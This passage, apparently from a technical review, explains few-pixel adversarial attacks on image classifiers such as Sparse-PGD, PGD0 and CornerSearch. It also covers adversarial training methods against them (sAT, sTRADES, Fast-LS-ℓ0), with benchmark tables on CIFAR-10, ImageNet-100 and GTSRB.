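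Measurements on real networks partly support this account. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) reports that ℓ∞ training made the input gradients of a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 sparser, more so at larger budgets, while ℓ2 training did not. A gradient concentrated on a few input values suggests that the network depends heavily on them. However, the study did not test few-pixel attacks, and gradients poorly predict the effect of a full pixel change, so this can be only part of the explanation.

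The order is also less firm than the ranges suggest. At 20 pixels, the weakest ℓ2-trained network did worse than every ℓ∞-trained one. Two training recipes appear in both groups and allow a closer comparison. With a WideResNet-28 trained on images from a diffusion model, ℓ2 training gave 10.2 percent and ℓ∞ training 5.9. With a ResNet-18 from another team, ℓ2 training gave 4.9 percent and ℓ∞ training 6.7, although ℓ2 training was ahead at 10 pixels. Only two networks were ℓ1-trained, and both have lower clean accuracy than any of the others.

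A stronger attack has since lowered most of these figures. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* retested all eight ℓ∞- and ℓ2-trained networks on part of the test set. If a picture counts as an error whenever either the new attack or Sparse-AutoAttack succeeds on it, accuracy at 20 pixels was 2.6 to 4.2 percent for the four ℓ∞-trained networks and 3.9 to 11.1 percent for the four ℓ2-trained ones. The paper did not retest the ℓ1-trained networks, so their 17 percent may also be too high.

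On ImageNet, ℓ∞ training may not help against attacks that change very few pixels. When the combined attacks could change 20 pixels, or 0.04 percent of the picture, an ordinary ResNet-50 kept 15.0 percent accuracy, and two ℓ∞-trained ResNet-50s kept 16.9 and 14.8 percent. At 50 pixels, the ordinary network fell to 2.0 percent, while both ℓ∞-trained networks kept 6.1 percent.

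## How to build a few-pixel attack fast enough for training

A network meant to resist few-pixel attacks probably has to train on them, and the attack has to run every time training uses a picture. Zhong and Liu train their CIFAR-10 networks for 100 epochs, so they attack 5 million pictures per run. The fastest attack in their timings takes 42 minutes for 1,000 pictures with a limit of 10,000 steps. At that rate, the attacks for one training run would take about 146 days on the same graphics card. With a limit of 20 steps, they would take about 7 hours.

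Zhong and Liu settled on 20 steps, which still makes training take about 21 times as much computation as ordinary training, or twice as much as PGD training with ten steps. A single step would take far less, but *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* reports that one-step attacks choose poor positions for the altered pixels, which causes catastrophic overfitting.

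The attack must also stay within the pixel limit while using most of it. With a limit of 20 pixels, an attack that changed 60 would force the network to resist changes outside the threat model, and the training examples would be too easy if it changed only 3.

### Attacks that look for the fewest pixels

Most early few-pixel attacks tried to change as few pixels as possible. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues, 2025) describes two of them. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) uses the network's derivatives to estimate how much each input value affects the output, then alters the most influential values. The one-pixel attack looks for a single damaging pixel by evolutionary search, which keeps a pool of candidate positions and colours, combines them into new candidates, and retains the better ones. It needs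 no gradient, but it must run the network on very many candidates, and it uses only one pixel of a 20-pixel budget.

SparseFool treats the decision boundary near a picture as flat and looks for a change with a small ℓ1 size that crosses it. In Croce and Hein's tests on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, JSMA and SparseFool always succeeded, but JSMA needed a median of 47 pixels and SparseFool 12, and neither is guaranteed to stay within a given number. Zhong and Liu had to cut SparseFool's perturbations down to the pixel limit afterwards, which made the attack much weaker.

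The attack that Heshmati and colleagues propose, ATOS, has no fixed limit either. It adds a smooth approximation of the number of changes to the attacker's objective:

Σ (1 − exp(−δᵢ²/2σ²))

With σ at 0.1, a change of 0.5 counts as almost exactly 1, a change of 0.05 counts as 0.12, and no change counts as 0. The pixel-by-pixel version first adds up the squared changes in a pixel's three channels, so that each pixel counts once. The attack balances this count against its success, so the number of altered pixels varies from picture to picture. Heshmati and colleagues consider it an advantage that users don't have to choose this number. That makes sense for finding out which parts of a picture a network relies on, but training needs a fixed limit on the number of altered pixels.

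Attacks of this kind also differ from the inner maximisation in their goal: they look for a picture just past the decision boundary, where the network is barely wrong, while the inner maximisation looks for the picture with the highest loss within the budget.

### Trying many combinations

Croce and Hein's CornerSearch needs no gradients. It first tests every pixel at eight extreme colours, with each channel at 0 or 1. For a CIFAR-10 picture, that means running the network on 8,192 altered pictures. It then ranks these one-pixel changes by how far each moves the network towards a wrong class, and combines changes drawn at random from the top N. The change ranked i has this probability of being drawn:

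P(i) = (2N − 2i + 1)/N²

CornerSearch tries combinations of two changes, then three, and so on until one succeeds. With N at 100, it is 199 times as likely to draw the best change as the hundredth. It cannot get stuck, because each combination is independent of the last. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, it needed a median of 2 pixels.

CornerSearch tries too many combinations to be useful for training. With Croce and Hein's settings, it runs the network almost 500,000 times on a picture that resists every attempt. For a 224 by 224 picture, the first stage alone would take about 400,000 runs. Zhong and Liu did not run CornerSearch on ImageNet-100 because they expected each test to take nearly a week on one graphics card.

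Sparse-RS, a random search that swaps pixels and keeps the swaps that help, is much faster, but it usually needs thousands of attempts per picture. Zhong and Liu trained with 20 steps of it and got hardly any robustness.

### PGD0 and SAIF

PGD0, also by Croce and Hein, was the first of these attacks designed for training. It is PGD with their exact projection onto the pixel limit. Croce and Hein ran it for 20 steps with 10 restarts and called it the best attack that needs little computation. On one ordinary CIFAR-10 network, changing up to 10 pixels with PGD0 reduced accuracy to 7.0 percent, compared with 57.0 for SparseFool and 2.2 for the much slower CornerSearch. PGD0 did less well on larger pictures. When the attacks could change 100 pixels of a 224 by 224 picture, PGD0 succeeded on 39.3 percent of pictures, SparseFool on 49.4 and CornerSearch on 64.0.

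The projection makes PGD0 prone to local optima. *SegPAR* (2026), which develops few-pixel attacks on networks that label every part of a picture, also notes this. PGD0 loses its changes to every pixel it restores, so it needs huge steps to bring in new ones. In Zhong and Liu's tests, the absolute changes in each step added up to about 471 before projection, an average of 0.15 for each value in a CIFAR-10 picture.

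SAIF, which Imtiaz and colleagues introduced in 2022, optimises the choice of pixels separately from the changes to their values. It updates both with the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which finds the point in the allowed set that looks best according to the gradient and moves part of the way towards it. This avoids the projection, but Zhong and Liu found that SAIF still gets trapped and does poorly against adversarially trained networks.

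### How Sparse-PGD works

Sparse-PGD first appeared in *Towards Efficient Training and Evaluation of Robust Models* (2024), and Zhong and Liu's 2025 version extends it to patches and other shapes. For separate pixels, it splits the perturbation as SAIF does:

δ = p × m

Here p stores a change for every value in the picture, including values the attack isn't altering. The mask m has one entry per pixel, which is 1 if the attack alters that pixel and 0 if not, and at most k entries may be 1. This pixel limit applies only to the mask, so the stored changes only have to keep the picture's values between 0 and 1. That limits each value separately, like an ℓ∞ budget, so ordinary sign steps work.

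The mask can't change gradually, so Sparse-PGD gives every pixel a score s that can. The attack goes as follows:

1. Draw random stored changes p and random scores s.
2. Pass each score through the sigmoid function, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which gives a number between 0 and 1. Set the mask to 1 for the k pixels with the largest results and to 0 for the rest.
3. Run the network on x + p × m and compute g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the perturbation.
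4. Move the stored changes by 0.25, up or down according to the sign of their gradient, and clip them so that every pixel value would stay between 0 and 1.
5. Move the scores along their own gradient, scaled so that the whole step has length β = 0.25√N, where N is the number of pixels.
6. Select the k largest again and stop if the network now misclassifies the picture. If the mask has stayed the same for three steps in a row, draw new random scores. Return to step 3.

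The steps are much larger than in a dense attack, and four of them move a value across its whole range. On CIFAR-10, β is 8, which changes a typical score by about 0.25.

Step 5 needs a gradient for the scores, and the exact one is useless. A small change in a score almost never alters which pixels are in the top k, so the exact gradient is zero nearly everywhere. Zhong and Liu leave the selection out of the derivative and use this approximation for pixel i:

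gradient of sᵢ ≈ σ′(sᵢ) × (sum of g × p over the pixel's colour channels)

The sum is a first-order estimate of how much the pixel's stored change adds to the loss, or would add if the mask included the pixel. Athalye and colleagues used the same kind of shortcut against thermometer encoding. The factor σ′(s) is 0.25 at a score of 0 and falls below 0.01 at a score of 5, so the scores move less as they become extreme. If the whole gradient becomes almost zero, the attack does not update the scores, because scaling the gradient up to length β would make them grow out of control.

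Unlike PGD0, Sparse-PGD keeps a score and a stored change for pixels outside the mask, which it is not currently altering. The score of such a pixel can rise over several steps until the pixel enters the mask.

### Two gradients for the stored changes

Zhong and Liu have two versions of step 4. One uses the sparse gradient, g × m, which is zero outside the mask, so the attack updates only the pixels it is currently altering. This matches the input the network receives, and Zhong and Liu consider it better for refining a promising choice of pixels. But the changes stored for the other pixels are not updated, so a pixel with a poor colour may never be selected.

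The unprojected gradient is g × σ(s), which updates every pixel. Zhong and Liu took the idea from methods for pruning networks, which score every weight using the whole network, not only the part they plan to keep. Step 4 uses only the sign of the gradient, and σ(s) is always positive, so this factor has no effect and the unprojected version takes a sign step on every value in the picture. This prepares pixels outside the mask for later use and is better for exploring new positions. However, those pixels still have their original colours when the attack computes the gradient, so the gradient is only a rough guide to the best new colour.

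### A four-pixel example

Take a picture of four grey pixels, each with the value 0.5, and let the attacker change two. The scores are 0.2, −0.1, 0.5 and 0.1, so the mask selects pixels 3 and 1. For four pixels, β is 0.5. Here is one step with each version:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| In the mask | Yes | No | Yes | No |
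| Stored change | 0.50 | −0.30 | −0.40 | 0.04 |
| Gradient g | 1.0 | 1.0 | −2.0 | 2.5 |
| Estimated effect on the loss, g × p | 0.50 | −0.30 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| New score | 0.46 | −0.26 | 0.89 | 0.15 |
| New stored change, sparse gradient | 0.50 | −0.30 | −0.50 | 0.04 |
| New stored change, unprojected gradient | 0.50 | −0.05 | −0.50 | 0.29 |

The score of pixel 4 has risen from 0.1 to 0.15, but the mask does not change because pixel 1 still has a higher score. Although the loss is most sensitive to pixel 4, the change stored for it is so small that selecting it seems to offer little benefit.

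Pixels 1 and 3 have now reached the ends of their ranges, so the picture stops changing. Suppose the gradient stays as in the table. With the sparse gradient, the stored change of pixel 4 remains at 0.04, and the scores of pixels 1 and 3 stay above its score. More steps would not change the picture, so the attack draws new scores after three steps with the same mask. With the unprojected gradient, the stored change of pixel 4 grows to 0.29 and then 0.50, so its score rises faster. On the third step it passes the score of pixel 1, 0.86 to 0.81, and the mask switches to pixels 3 and 4 before the attack has to draw new scores.

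A restart replaces only the scores, so the attack keeps the colours that it has already worked out. The restarts make a large difference. Zhong and Liu built up the sparse-gradient version piece by piece and tested it on an ℓ1-trained CIFAR-10 network at 20 pixels:

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| PGD0 without restarts | 49.4% |
| Perturbation split into changes and mask | 58.0% |
| With continuous scores for the mask | 33.9% |
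| With random restarts of the scores | 18.1% |

On its own, splitting the perturbation weakened the attack. It helped only once the mask had continuous scores. Adding restarts then cut the remaining robust accuracy by almost half.

These tests allowed thousands of steps, enough for hundreds of restarts. A 20-step attack allows only a few, and each one discards the earlier updates to the scores. Zhong and Liu therefore restart after ten unchanged steps instead of three when they use the attack in training.

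The exact settings matter little in long attacks. On the same network, robust accuracy stayed between 18.1 and 19.6 percent as the step size for the stored changes varied from 1/16 to 1. Varying the number of unchanged steps before a restart from one to ten made a difference of at most 0.4 points. Short attacks are probably more sensitive, since with a step size of 1/16 a value could need 16 of the 20 steps to cross its range. Several refinements that help dense attacks, including momentum and the adaptive step size of Auto-PGD, did not improve Sparse-PGD.

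### Strength and running time

Zhong and Liu ran each attack for 10,000 steps or until it stopped improving. The accuracy columns below are for CIFAR-10 networks at 20 pixels. The times are for 1,000 pictures on an Nvidia V100 graphics card, using a network trained against few-pixel attacks.

| Attack | Time | Ordinary network | ℓ∞-trained | ℓ2-trained | ℓ1-trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
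| SparseFool | 92 min | 17.5% | 52.6% | 56.3% | 65.4% |
| SAIF | 122 min | 3.2% | 40.4% | 49.5% | 55.6% |
| PGD0 | 750 min | 0.4% | 25.2% | 22.5% | 39.8% |
| CornerSearch | 604 min | 1.2% | 26.7% | 34.5% | 32.3% |
| Sparse-RS | 59 min | 0.0% | 6.1% | 12.7% | 25.0% |
| Sparse-PGD, sparse gradient | 42 min | 0.0% | 9.0% | 9.1% | 17.9% |
| Sparse-PGD, unprojected gradient | 45 min | 0.0% | 15.6% | 8.5% | 18.8% |

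Both versions of Sparse-PGD were faster than every other attack and stronger than every other gradient-based attack. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* confirms the advantage over PGD0 on nine CIFAR-10 networks that other researchers had trained against ℓ∞ or ℓ2 attacks. PGD0 reduced their accuracy to between 15 and 30 percent, and the sparse-gradient version of Sparse-PGD reduced it to between 6 and 15 percent. Sparse-PGD's advantage over newer attacks is less consistent. On ImageNet at 50 pixels, the σ-zero attack, which minimises a smooth approximation of the number of changes, was stronger than Sparse-PGD on two of five networks.

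The sparse gradient worked better on all four ℓ∞-trained networks that Zhong and Liu tested, and the unprojected gradient worked better on three of the four ℓ2-trained ones. Zhong and Liu call the two versions complementary, but running both added little in the later paper's CIFAR-10 results. When a success by either version counted, accuracy was at most 1.4 points lower than with the better version alone.

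The running times are a less reliable comparison of the methods than they seem, because they also depend on the code and the test settings. With Zhong and Liu's settings, SAIF takes at most 3,000 steps per picture and Sparse-PGD up to 10,000, yet SAIF took almost three times as long. Both mainly need one forward and one backward pass per step, so much of the difference must come from how efficient the code is. PGD0's 750 minutes cover up to 15,000 steps per picture, because the test used five restarts for each of nine wrong classes and five more aimed at any error. A short run of PGD0 takes little computation, as Croce and Hein intended.

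Sparse-PGD is still faster than Sparse-RS in the later paper. On an Nvidia L40, the sparse-gradient version took 117 to 172 seconds per 1,000 pictures, and Sparse-RS took 277 to 423. These times are much shorter than the earlier ones partly because the networks were easier to fool, and both attacks stop processing a picture once they succeed.

For training, an attack's strength after a few steps matters more than its strength after 10,000. Zhong and Liu compared Sparse-PGD with Sparse-RS at 20 to 10,000 steps. On ordinary networks and those trained against dense or ℓ1 attacks, Sparse-PGD was much stronger below about 1,000 steps, and Sparse-RS became very weak below about 100. The gap was larger on ImageNet-100, whose images have far more pixels to choose from.

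Comparing equal numbers of steps favours Sparse-PGD, because a step of Sparse-RS needs no backward pass. If a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes, 20 steps of Sparse-PGD take as much as 60 of Sparse-RS. Sparse-RS is still very weak at 60 steps, so the conclusion holds. Zhong and Liu do not show the same comparison for PGD0 or SAIF, so the evidence that Sparse-PGD beats those attacks within 20 steps comes mainly from how robust the trained networks are.

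Sparse-PGD also accepts every step, even one that lowers the loss, so misleading gradients can steer it away from a good attack, and running more steps does not fix this. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* shows that a related attack becomes much stronger if it keeps only the steps that raise the loss. Checking this takes no extra passes, because the attack already runs the network on each new picture. The paper used this rule only to test networks that were already trained, so its value in a 20-step inner attack is unknown.

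## How to train against few-pixel attacks, and what it achieves

The first networks trained on few-pixel attacks resisted little except the attack used to train them. Zhong and Liu trained CIFAR-10 networks on PGD0 with a limit of 20 pixels, using Croce and Hein's settings. One network used ordinary adversarial training, and the other used the TRADES loss, which penalises predictions that change under attack. They kept 56.0 and 61.1 percent accuracy under a longer run of PGD0, but only 2.4 and 4.5 percent under Sparse-AutoAttack. Networks trained without few-pixel attacks did better under Sparse-AutoAttack, keeping 5 to 7 percent after ℓ∞ training and about 17 percent after ℓ1 training.

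PGD0 easily gets stuck on a poor choice of pixels, so a network can probably lower its training loss by making PGD0 get stuck more often. This does not protect the network against an attack that searches differently, much as early FGSM training did not protect networks against PGD.

### Truncation, and the claim that training alone fails

Beliaev, Hassani and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks*, concluded that adversarial training alone fails against few-pixel attacks and that the network itself has to change. An ordinary unit in the first layer multiplies each of the d input values by a weight and adds up the products. Their truncated unit sorts the products into s₁, s₂, …, s_d, drops the k largest and the k smallest, and adds up the rest:

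⟨w, x⟩ₖ = sₖ₊₁ + sₖ₊₂ + … + s_d₋ₖ

For example, take five products of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and an attacker who can replace one of them with −100. If the attacker replaces the 0.5, the ordinary sum falls from 1.5 to −99. With k at 1, the truncated sum falls only from 0.9 to 0.6, because the unit drops the −100 and the 0.4.

Beliaev and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for truncation, for two classes with normally distributed features and a linear classifier with the best possible weights. As d grows, the truncated classifier tolerates roughly as many altered values as any classifier could. For instance, if the best classifier tolerates about d^0.4 altered values, so does the truncated one, apart from factors that grow more slowly than any power of d.

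Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani (2024), in *Generalization Properties of Adversarial Training for ℓ0-Bounded Adversarial Attacks*, removed the assumption about the distribution. They proved that adversarial training with a perfect attack approaches the best truncated linear classifier as the number of training examples n grows. The main term in their bound on the remaining gap in robust error is:

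c · √( d · log( en[C(d, 2k) + C(d, 2)] / d ) / n )

C(d, 2k) is the number of ways to choose 2k of the d values, and c is an unspecified constant. For 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and 20 colour pixels (60 values), the square root is about 5.6. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative here unless c is small. If c were 1, reducing the term to 0.1 would take about 158 million pictures.

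In their experiments, Beliaev and colleagues trained networks with and without truncation on adversarial examples, then tested them with 5,000 queries of Sparse-RS:

| Network after adversarial training | Clean accuracy | 3 pixels | 8 pixels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, ordinary first layer | 98.02% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| MNIST, truncated first layer | 98.73% | 92.97% | 58.79% |
| CIFAR, no truncation | 87.68% | 39.65% | 26.36% |
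| CIFAR, with truncation | 87.27% | 67.77% | 53.13% |

Truncation clearly helped, but the CIFAR network without it kept some robustness, so the results don't fully support the claim that training alone fails. The attack was also unusually powerful because it could set pixels up to 100 times outside the normal range, and a single such pixel can dominate an ordinary sum. Beliaev and colleagues ran another attack, which looks for the fewest pixels, with and without restricting values to the normal range. The restriction raised the median number of pixels needed to fool the ordinary MNIST network from 1 to 13. For the truncated network, the median rose from 17 to 21.

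The training attack, Sparse-RS with 300 queries, was also weak. Training reused each set of adversarial examples for several epochs, so the network could learn those examples without becoming robust to new ones.

Zhong and Liu's sAT and sTRADES train an ordinary network, using Sparse-PGD to generate new attacks for every batch. Their success at 20 pixels shows that adversarial training can work without truncation when pixel values have to be valid, but not whether it could work alone against unlimited values. Truncation might also improve an sAT network, though Beliaev and colleagues tested truncation only against attacks that use no gradients.

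### The recipe for sAT and sTRADES

sAT is ordinary adversarial training with Sparse-PGD as the inner attack, and sTRADES uses the TRADES loss for the weight update. To withstand 20 altered pixels on CIFAR-10, training does the following for each batch of 128 pictures:

1. Choose at random between the sparse-gradient and unprojected-gradient versions of Sparse-PGD.
2. Run up to 20 steps of the attack with a limit of 120 pixels, raising the cross-entropy. Draw new random scores only if the selected pixels have stayed the same for ten steps.
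3. Stop attacking a picture as soon as the network misclassifies it.
4. Update the weights to lower the cross-entropy on the altered pictures for sAT, or the TRADES loss for sTRADES.

The network is a small ResNet with softplus, a smooth replacement for ReLU, and training lasts 100 epochs. Zhong and Liu varied three of the settings for sTRADES, one at a time, and measured robust accuracy at 20 pixels:

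| Setting | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Gradient: always sparse | 41.5% |
| Gradient: always unprojected | 39.4% |
| Gradient: switching every 5 epochs | 51.5% |
| Gradient: random for each batch | 61.7% |
| Unchanged steps before new scores: 3 | 51.7% |
| Unchanged steps before new scores: 10 | 61.7% |
| Unchanged steps before new scores: 20 | 60.0% |
| Training limit: 20 pixels | 34.0% |
| Training limit: 40 pixels | 39.7% |
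| Training limit: 80 pixels | 54.5% |
| Training limit: 120 pixels | 61.7% |
| Training limit: 160 pixels | 60.2% |
| Training limit: 200 pixels | 55.5% |

Choosing the gradient at random adds 20 points and takes no extra computation. A network trained against only one version of the attack can presumably learn to misdirect that version, and varying the attack makes this harder. Restarts seem to matter little in training. Waiting for 20 unchanged steps before restarting works almost as well as waiting for ten, even though a 20-step attack can then hardly ever restart.

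A network meant to withstand changes to 20 pixels is trained against changes to 120, more than the threat model allows, because a short attack chooses its pixels badly. If a strong attack would alter a particular 20 of the 1,024 pixels, a random choice of 20 includes on average 0.4 of them, and a random choice of 120 includes 2.3. Sparse-PGD chooses better than random, but the larger limit helps it in the same way. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* found that the training attack's pixels overlapped more with those of Sparse-AutoAttack as the training limit rose.

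Stopping at the first misclassification keeps these large attacks from becoming too damaging. Without that rule, 20-step sAT collapsed with a training limit of 40 pixels and diverged with a limit of 120.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Zhong and Liu trained a separate network for each test limit. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then robust accuracy under Sparse-AutoAttack:

| Training | 10 pixels | 15 pixels | 20 pixels |
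| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 93.9% / 0.5% | 93.9% / 0.0% | 93.9% / 0.0% |
| PGD0 | 85.8% / 15.1% | 83.7% / 5.6% | 77.5% / 2.4% |
| PGD0 with TRADES | 90.6% / 13.9% | 90.5% / 7.1% | 90.0% / 4.5% |
| sAT | 86.4% / 57.4% | 80.9% / 37.6% | 84.5% / 36.2% |
| sTRADES | 89.8% / 71.6% | 90.3% / 63.7% | 89.8% / 61.7% |

At 20 pixels, sTRADES is more than three times as robust as the best ℓ1-trained network and also more accurate on clean pictures. It beats sAT on both measures at every pixel limit. Zhong and Liu describe sAT as relatively unstable. One sign of this in the table is that the sAT network trained for 15 pixels is less accurate on clean pictures than the one trained for 20, although defending against 15-pixel changes is easier.

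The results were similar on CIFAR-100 at 10 pixels, where sAT reached 41.6 percent robust accuracy and sTRADES reached 50.2 percent, compared with 18.5 percent for the better of two ℓ1-trained networks.

One research group at City University of Hong Kong developed sAT, sTRADES, Sparse-PGD and Sparse-AutoAttack and also ran these comparisons. However, the scores do not depend only on the group's own attack, because another team designed Sparse-RS, the part of Sparse-AutoAttack that causes most of the accuracy loss in the sAT and sTRADES networks. Both networks resist Sparse-PGD much better than Sparse-RS, which is a symptom of gradient masking. Beliaev and colleagues' CIFAR results give some independent support for training on few-pixel attacks, though their networks were less robust and they used a different threat model. A replication would need another team to train these networks and attack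 them with its own methods.

### Larger pictures and traffic signs

Zhong and Liu also trained sAT on ImageNet-100 and on GTSRB, a German collection of traffic-sign photographs. They resized the signs to 224 by 224 pixels, set the training limit at 1,200 pixels for both datasets, and tested on 500 pictures from each:

| Training | ImageNet-100, 200 pixels: clean / robust | GTSRB, 600 pixels: clean / robust |
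| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 83.0% / 0.0% | 99.9% / 0.3% |
| PGD0 | 76.0% / 1.8% | 99.8% / 0.0% |
| sAT | 86.2% / 61.2% | 99.8% / 85.4% |

With 500 pictures, the standard error of the 61.2 percent is about 2 points, so the improvement over PGD0 is far too large to be due to chance. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* later reported an sTRADES network for ImageNet-100 with 84.8 percent clean and 75.8 percent robust accuracy. Training it took 359 hours, about 15 days, on one graphics card.

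The GTSRB score of 85.4 percent is harder to interpret because part of it may reflect the difficulty of attacking large pictures. The original signs are as small as 15 by 15 pixels, and enlarging them spreads each original pixel over many new ones, so an isolated altered pixel may have little effect. In the later experiments, which used signs of 32 by 32 pixels, sAT kept only 43.2 percent, although the limit of 12 pixels was again about 1.2 percent of the picture. The networks also differed, but according to the later study, Sparse-RS succeeds much more often on the smaller signs because it has fewer pixels to search.

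### What the training costs in clean accuracy

On CIFAR-10 at 20 pixels, sAT lowers clean accuracy by 9.4 points and sTRADES by 4.1. If all mistakes are equally harmful, the sAT network is better than the ordinary one only when more than about 21 percent of inputs are attacks. For sTRADES, the threshold is about 6 percent. sTRADES probably keeps more clean accuracy because its loss includes clean pictures, while sAT trains only on pictures with up to 120 altered pixels.

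On ImageNet-100, sAT appears to raise clean accuracy from 83.0 to 86.2 percent. The difference is 16 pictures out of 500, so it could be partly luck. It could also be a real benefit of data augmentation, since training with some pixels altered may discourage a network from relying on small details. In that case, other kinds of augmentation might improve the ordinary network just as much. Five other ImageNet-100 networks trained against Sparse-PGD had clean accuracies from 80.0 to 84.8 percent. These results suggest that the training does little harm to clean accuracy on these pictures, but they are weak evidence of an improvement.

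It is unclear whether training against few-pixel attacks lowers clean accuracy less than training against dense ones, because the answer depends on which budgets one compares. PGD training at 8/255 lowered the clean accuracy of a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 by 12.2 points, but Tsipras and colleagues found that ℓ∞ training at 2/255 lowered clean accuracy by only 2.6 points. A budget of 20 pixels is no more equivalent to 8/255 than to 2/255. Unlike PGD training, sTRADES also includes clean pictures in its loss, and many published ℓ∞-trained networks are larger or use extra data. A fair comparison would use the same network, data and loss, and would still need a reason for matching one budget with the other.

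### Why one-step training collapses

Most of the computation in sAT goes to the 20 attack steps. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training against ℓ0 Bounded Perturbations*, tried to reduce them to one. One-step sAT had 0.0 percent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and one-step sTRADES had 31.0 percent, about half the 20-step figure.

This is catastrophic overfitting, but it looks different from the dense case, where robustness to strong attacks vanishes within a few batches. In one-step sAT, clean accuracy swings widely throughout training, and the network classifies attacked training pictures better than clean ones. The attack uses the correct label to compute its changes, so the altered pixels probably give the network clues about it.

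In the dense case, a one-step attack often moves in a useful direction but goes too far, past the point where the loss peaks. To check for this, *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* scaled down the one-step changes. A network trained and attacked with a limit of 20 pixels gave these results:

| Share of the one-step change applied | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| 0 (clean pictures) | 77.5% |
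| 0.1 | 69.8% |
| 0.2 | 69.1% |
| 0.4 | 80.4% |
| 0.6 | 88.0% |
| 1 | 90.4% |

The one-step attack fooled the network on at most a third of the pictures, however it was scaled, while Sparse-AutoAttack fooled it on all of them. The two attacks chose almost completely different pixels. So the one-step attack fails mainly because it alters the wrong pixels, not because it alters them by the wrong amount. A single step changes a typical pixel's score by only about 0.25, so the random starting scores still largely determine which pixels the attack selects.

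This is also why remedies from dense training did not transfer. GradAlign keeps the gradient reliable over short distances, but that does not help find better pixels, and robust accuracy stayed at 0.0 percent. Raising the training limit to 120 pixels does improve the choice of pixels, but in one-step sAT it reduced clean accuracy to 32.5 percent and left robust accuracy at 0.0 percent.

### A rougher loss surface

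The choice of pixels also makes the weights harder to train. After a small weight update, the strongest attack on a picture may use entirely different pixels, and the gradient for the next update then changes abruptly. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* expresses this as a bound on how much the gradient of the worst-case loss can differ between weights θ₁ and θ₂:

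gradient difference ≤ A‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + B‖δ₁ − δ₂‖ + C

Here δ₁ and δ₂ are the strongest attacks at the two sets of weights, and A, B and C are constants that depend on the network. As the weights move closer together, the first term shrinks to zero, but the second may not. Two attacks that each recolour 120 pixels, with none in common, can be an ℓ2 distance of 26.8 apart. Two ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255 are at most 3.5 apart, and two ℓ2 attacks at 0.5 are at most 1 apart.

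An upper bound shows only that the loss surface could be rough, so the researchers also measured its roughness. The loss curved more sharply with the weights under few-pixel attacks than under ℓ∞, ℓ2 or ℓ1 attacks, even when the attacker could change only one pixel. They also compared the weight gradients produced by a one-step attack and a long attack. The average distance between them was 15.8 for one-pixel attacks and below 0.001 for the other three kinds.

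These measurements probably exaggerate the effect of the threat model. Only the few-pixel network had suffered catastrophic overfitting, so some of the roughness may be a result of this collapse rather than its cause. One of the other networks had also been trained with GradAlign, which is designed to make the loss smoother. Better evidence comes from 20-step sAT, where attacking past the first misclassification led to both larger gradients and collapse.

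### Soft labels and a mixed loss

The remedy combines two ways of smoothing the loss. A mixed loss gives the clean picture some of the weight, so that a sudden change of attack affects only part of the gradient:

loss = (1 − α) · clean loss + α · attacked loss

With α at 0.75, the term B‖δ₁ − δ₂‖ in the bound shrinks by a quarter. A soft label assigns probabilities to the classes instead of full certainty to the correct one. The soft labels here come from self-adaptive training. Each picture starts with its ordinary label, and from halfway through training the label moves a tenth of the way towards the network's prediction at each epoch. If the network keeps giving the correct class a probability of 0.7, the label's value for that class falls from 1 to 0.97 after one epoch and to about 0.80 after ten.

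TRADES already does a little of both, since it adds a clean loss and compares the attacked prediction with the clean one instead of with a fixed label. The researchers combined these methods with N-FGSM, which adds noise before the attack step. For few-pixel attacks, the noise alters up to twice as many random pixels as the attack. All the results are for one-step training on CIFAR-10, tested at 20 pixels:

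| Added to the training | sAT | Mixed loss | sTRADES | sTRADES with an attack on the change in prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.0% | 2.6% | 31.0% | 55.4% |
| Noise | 0.3% | 17.5% | 46.9% | 55.9% |
| Self-adaptive labels | 29.3% | 30.3% | 61.4% | 59.4% |
| Both | 43.8% | 39.2% | 63.0% | 62.6% |

One-step sTRADES with both additions is called Fast-LS-ℓ0. Most of its gain comes from the self-adaptive labels, which alone raise sTRADES from 31.0 to 61.4 percent.

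The theory behind soft labels does not fully explain this gain. It gives a smaller bound on how fast the loss can change for any soft label, but label smoothing, which moves a fixed share of the probability to the wrong classes, left one-step training at 0.0 percent. Using the network's own predictions must therefore matter too. Perhaps training then stops pushing the network to fit pictures that it cannot classify confidently.

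Here is how Fast-LS-ℓ0 compares with 20-step training on the same graphics card:

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Steps | Time | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| sAT | 20 | 5 h 16 min | 84.5% | 36.2% |
| sTRADES | 20 | 5 h 30 min | 89.8% | 61.7% |
| sTRADES with both additions | 20 | 5 h 22 min | 82.2% | 65.5% |
| Fast-LS-ℓ0 | 1 | 50 min | 82.5% | 63.0% |

Fast-LS-ℓ0 comes within 2.5 points of the best 20-step result in less than a sixth of the time. Over three runs, robust accuracy varied by about 0.7 points for both methods, so the gap is probably real. The gap was wider on ImageNet-100, where Fast-LS-ℓ0 reached 72.4 percent in 44 hours and sTRADES with both additions reached 77.8 percent in 360 hours.

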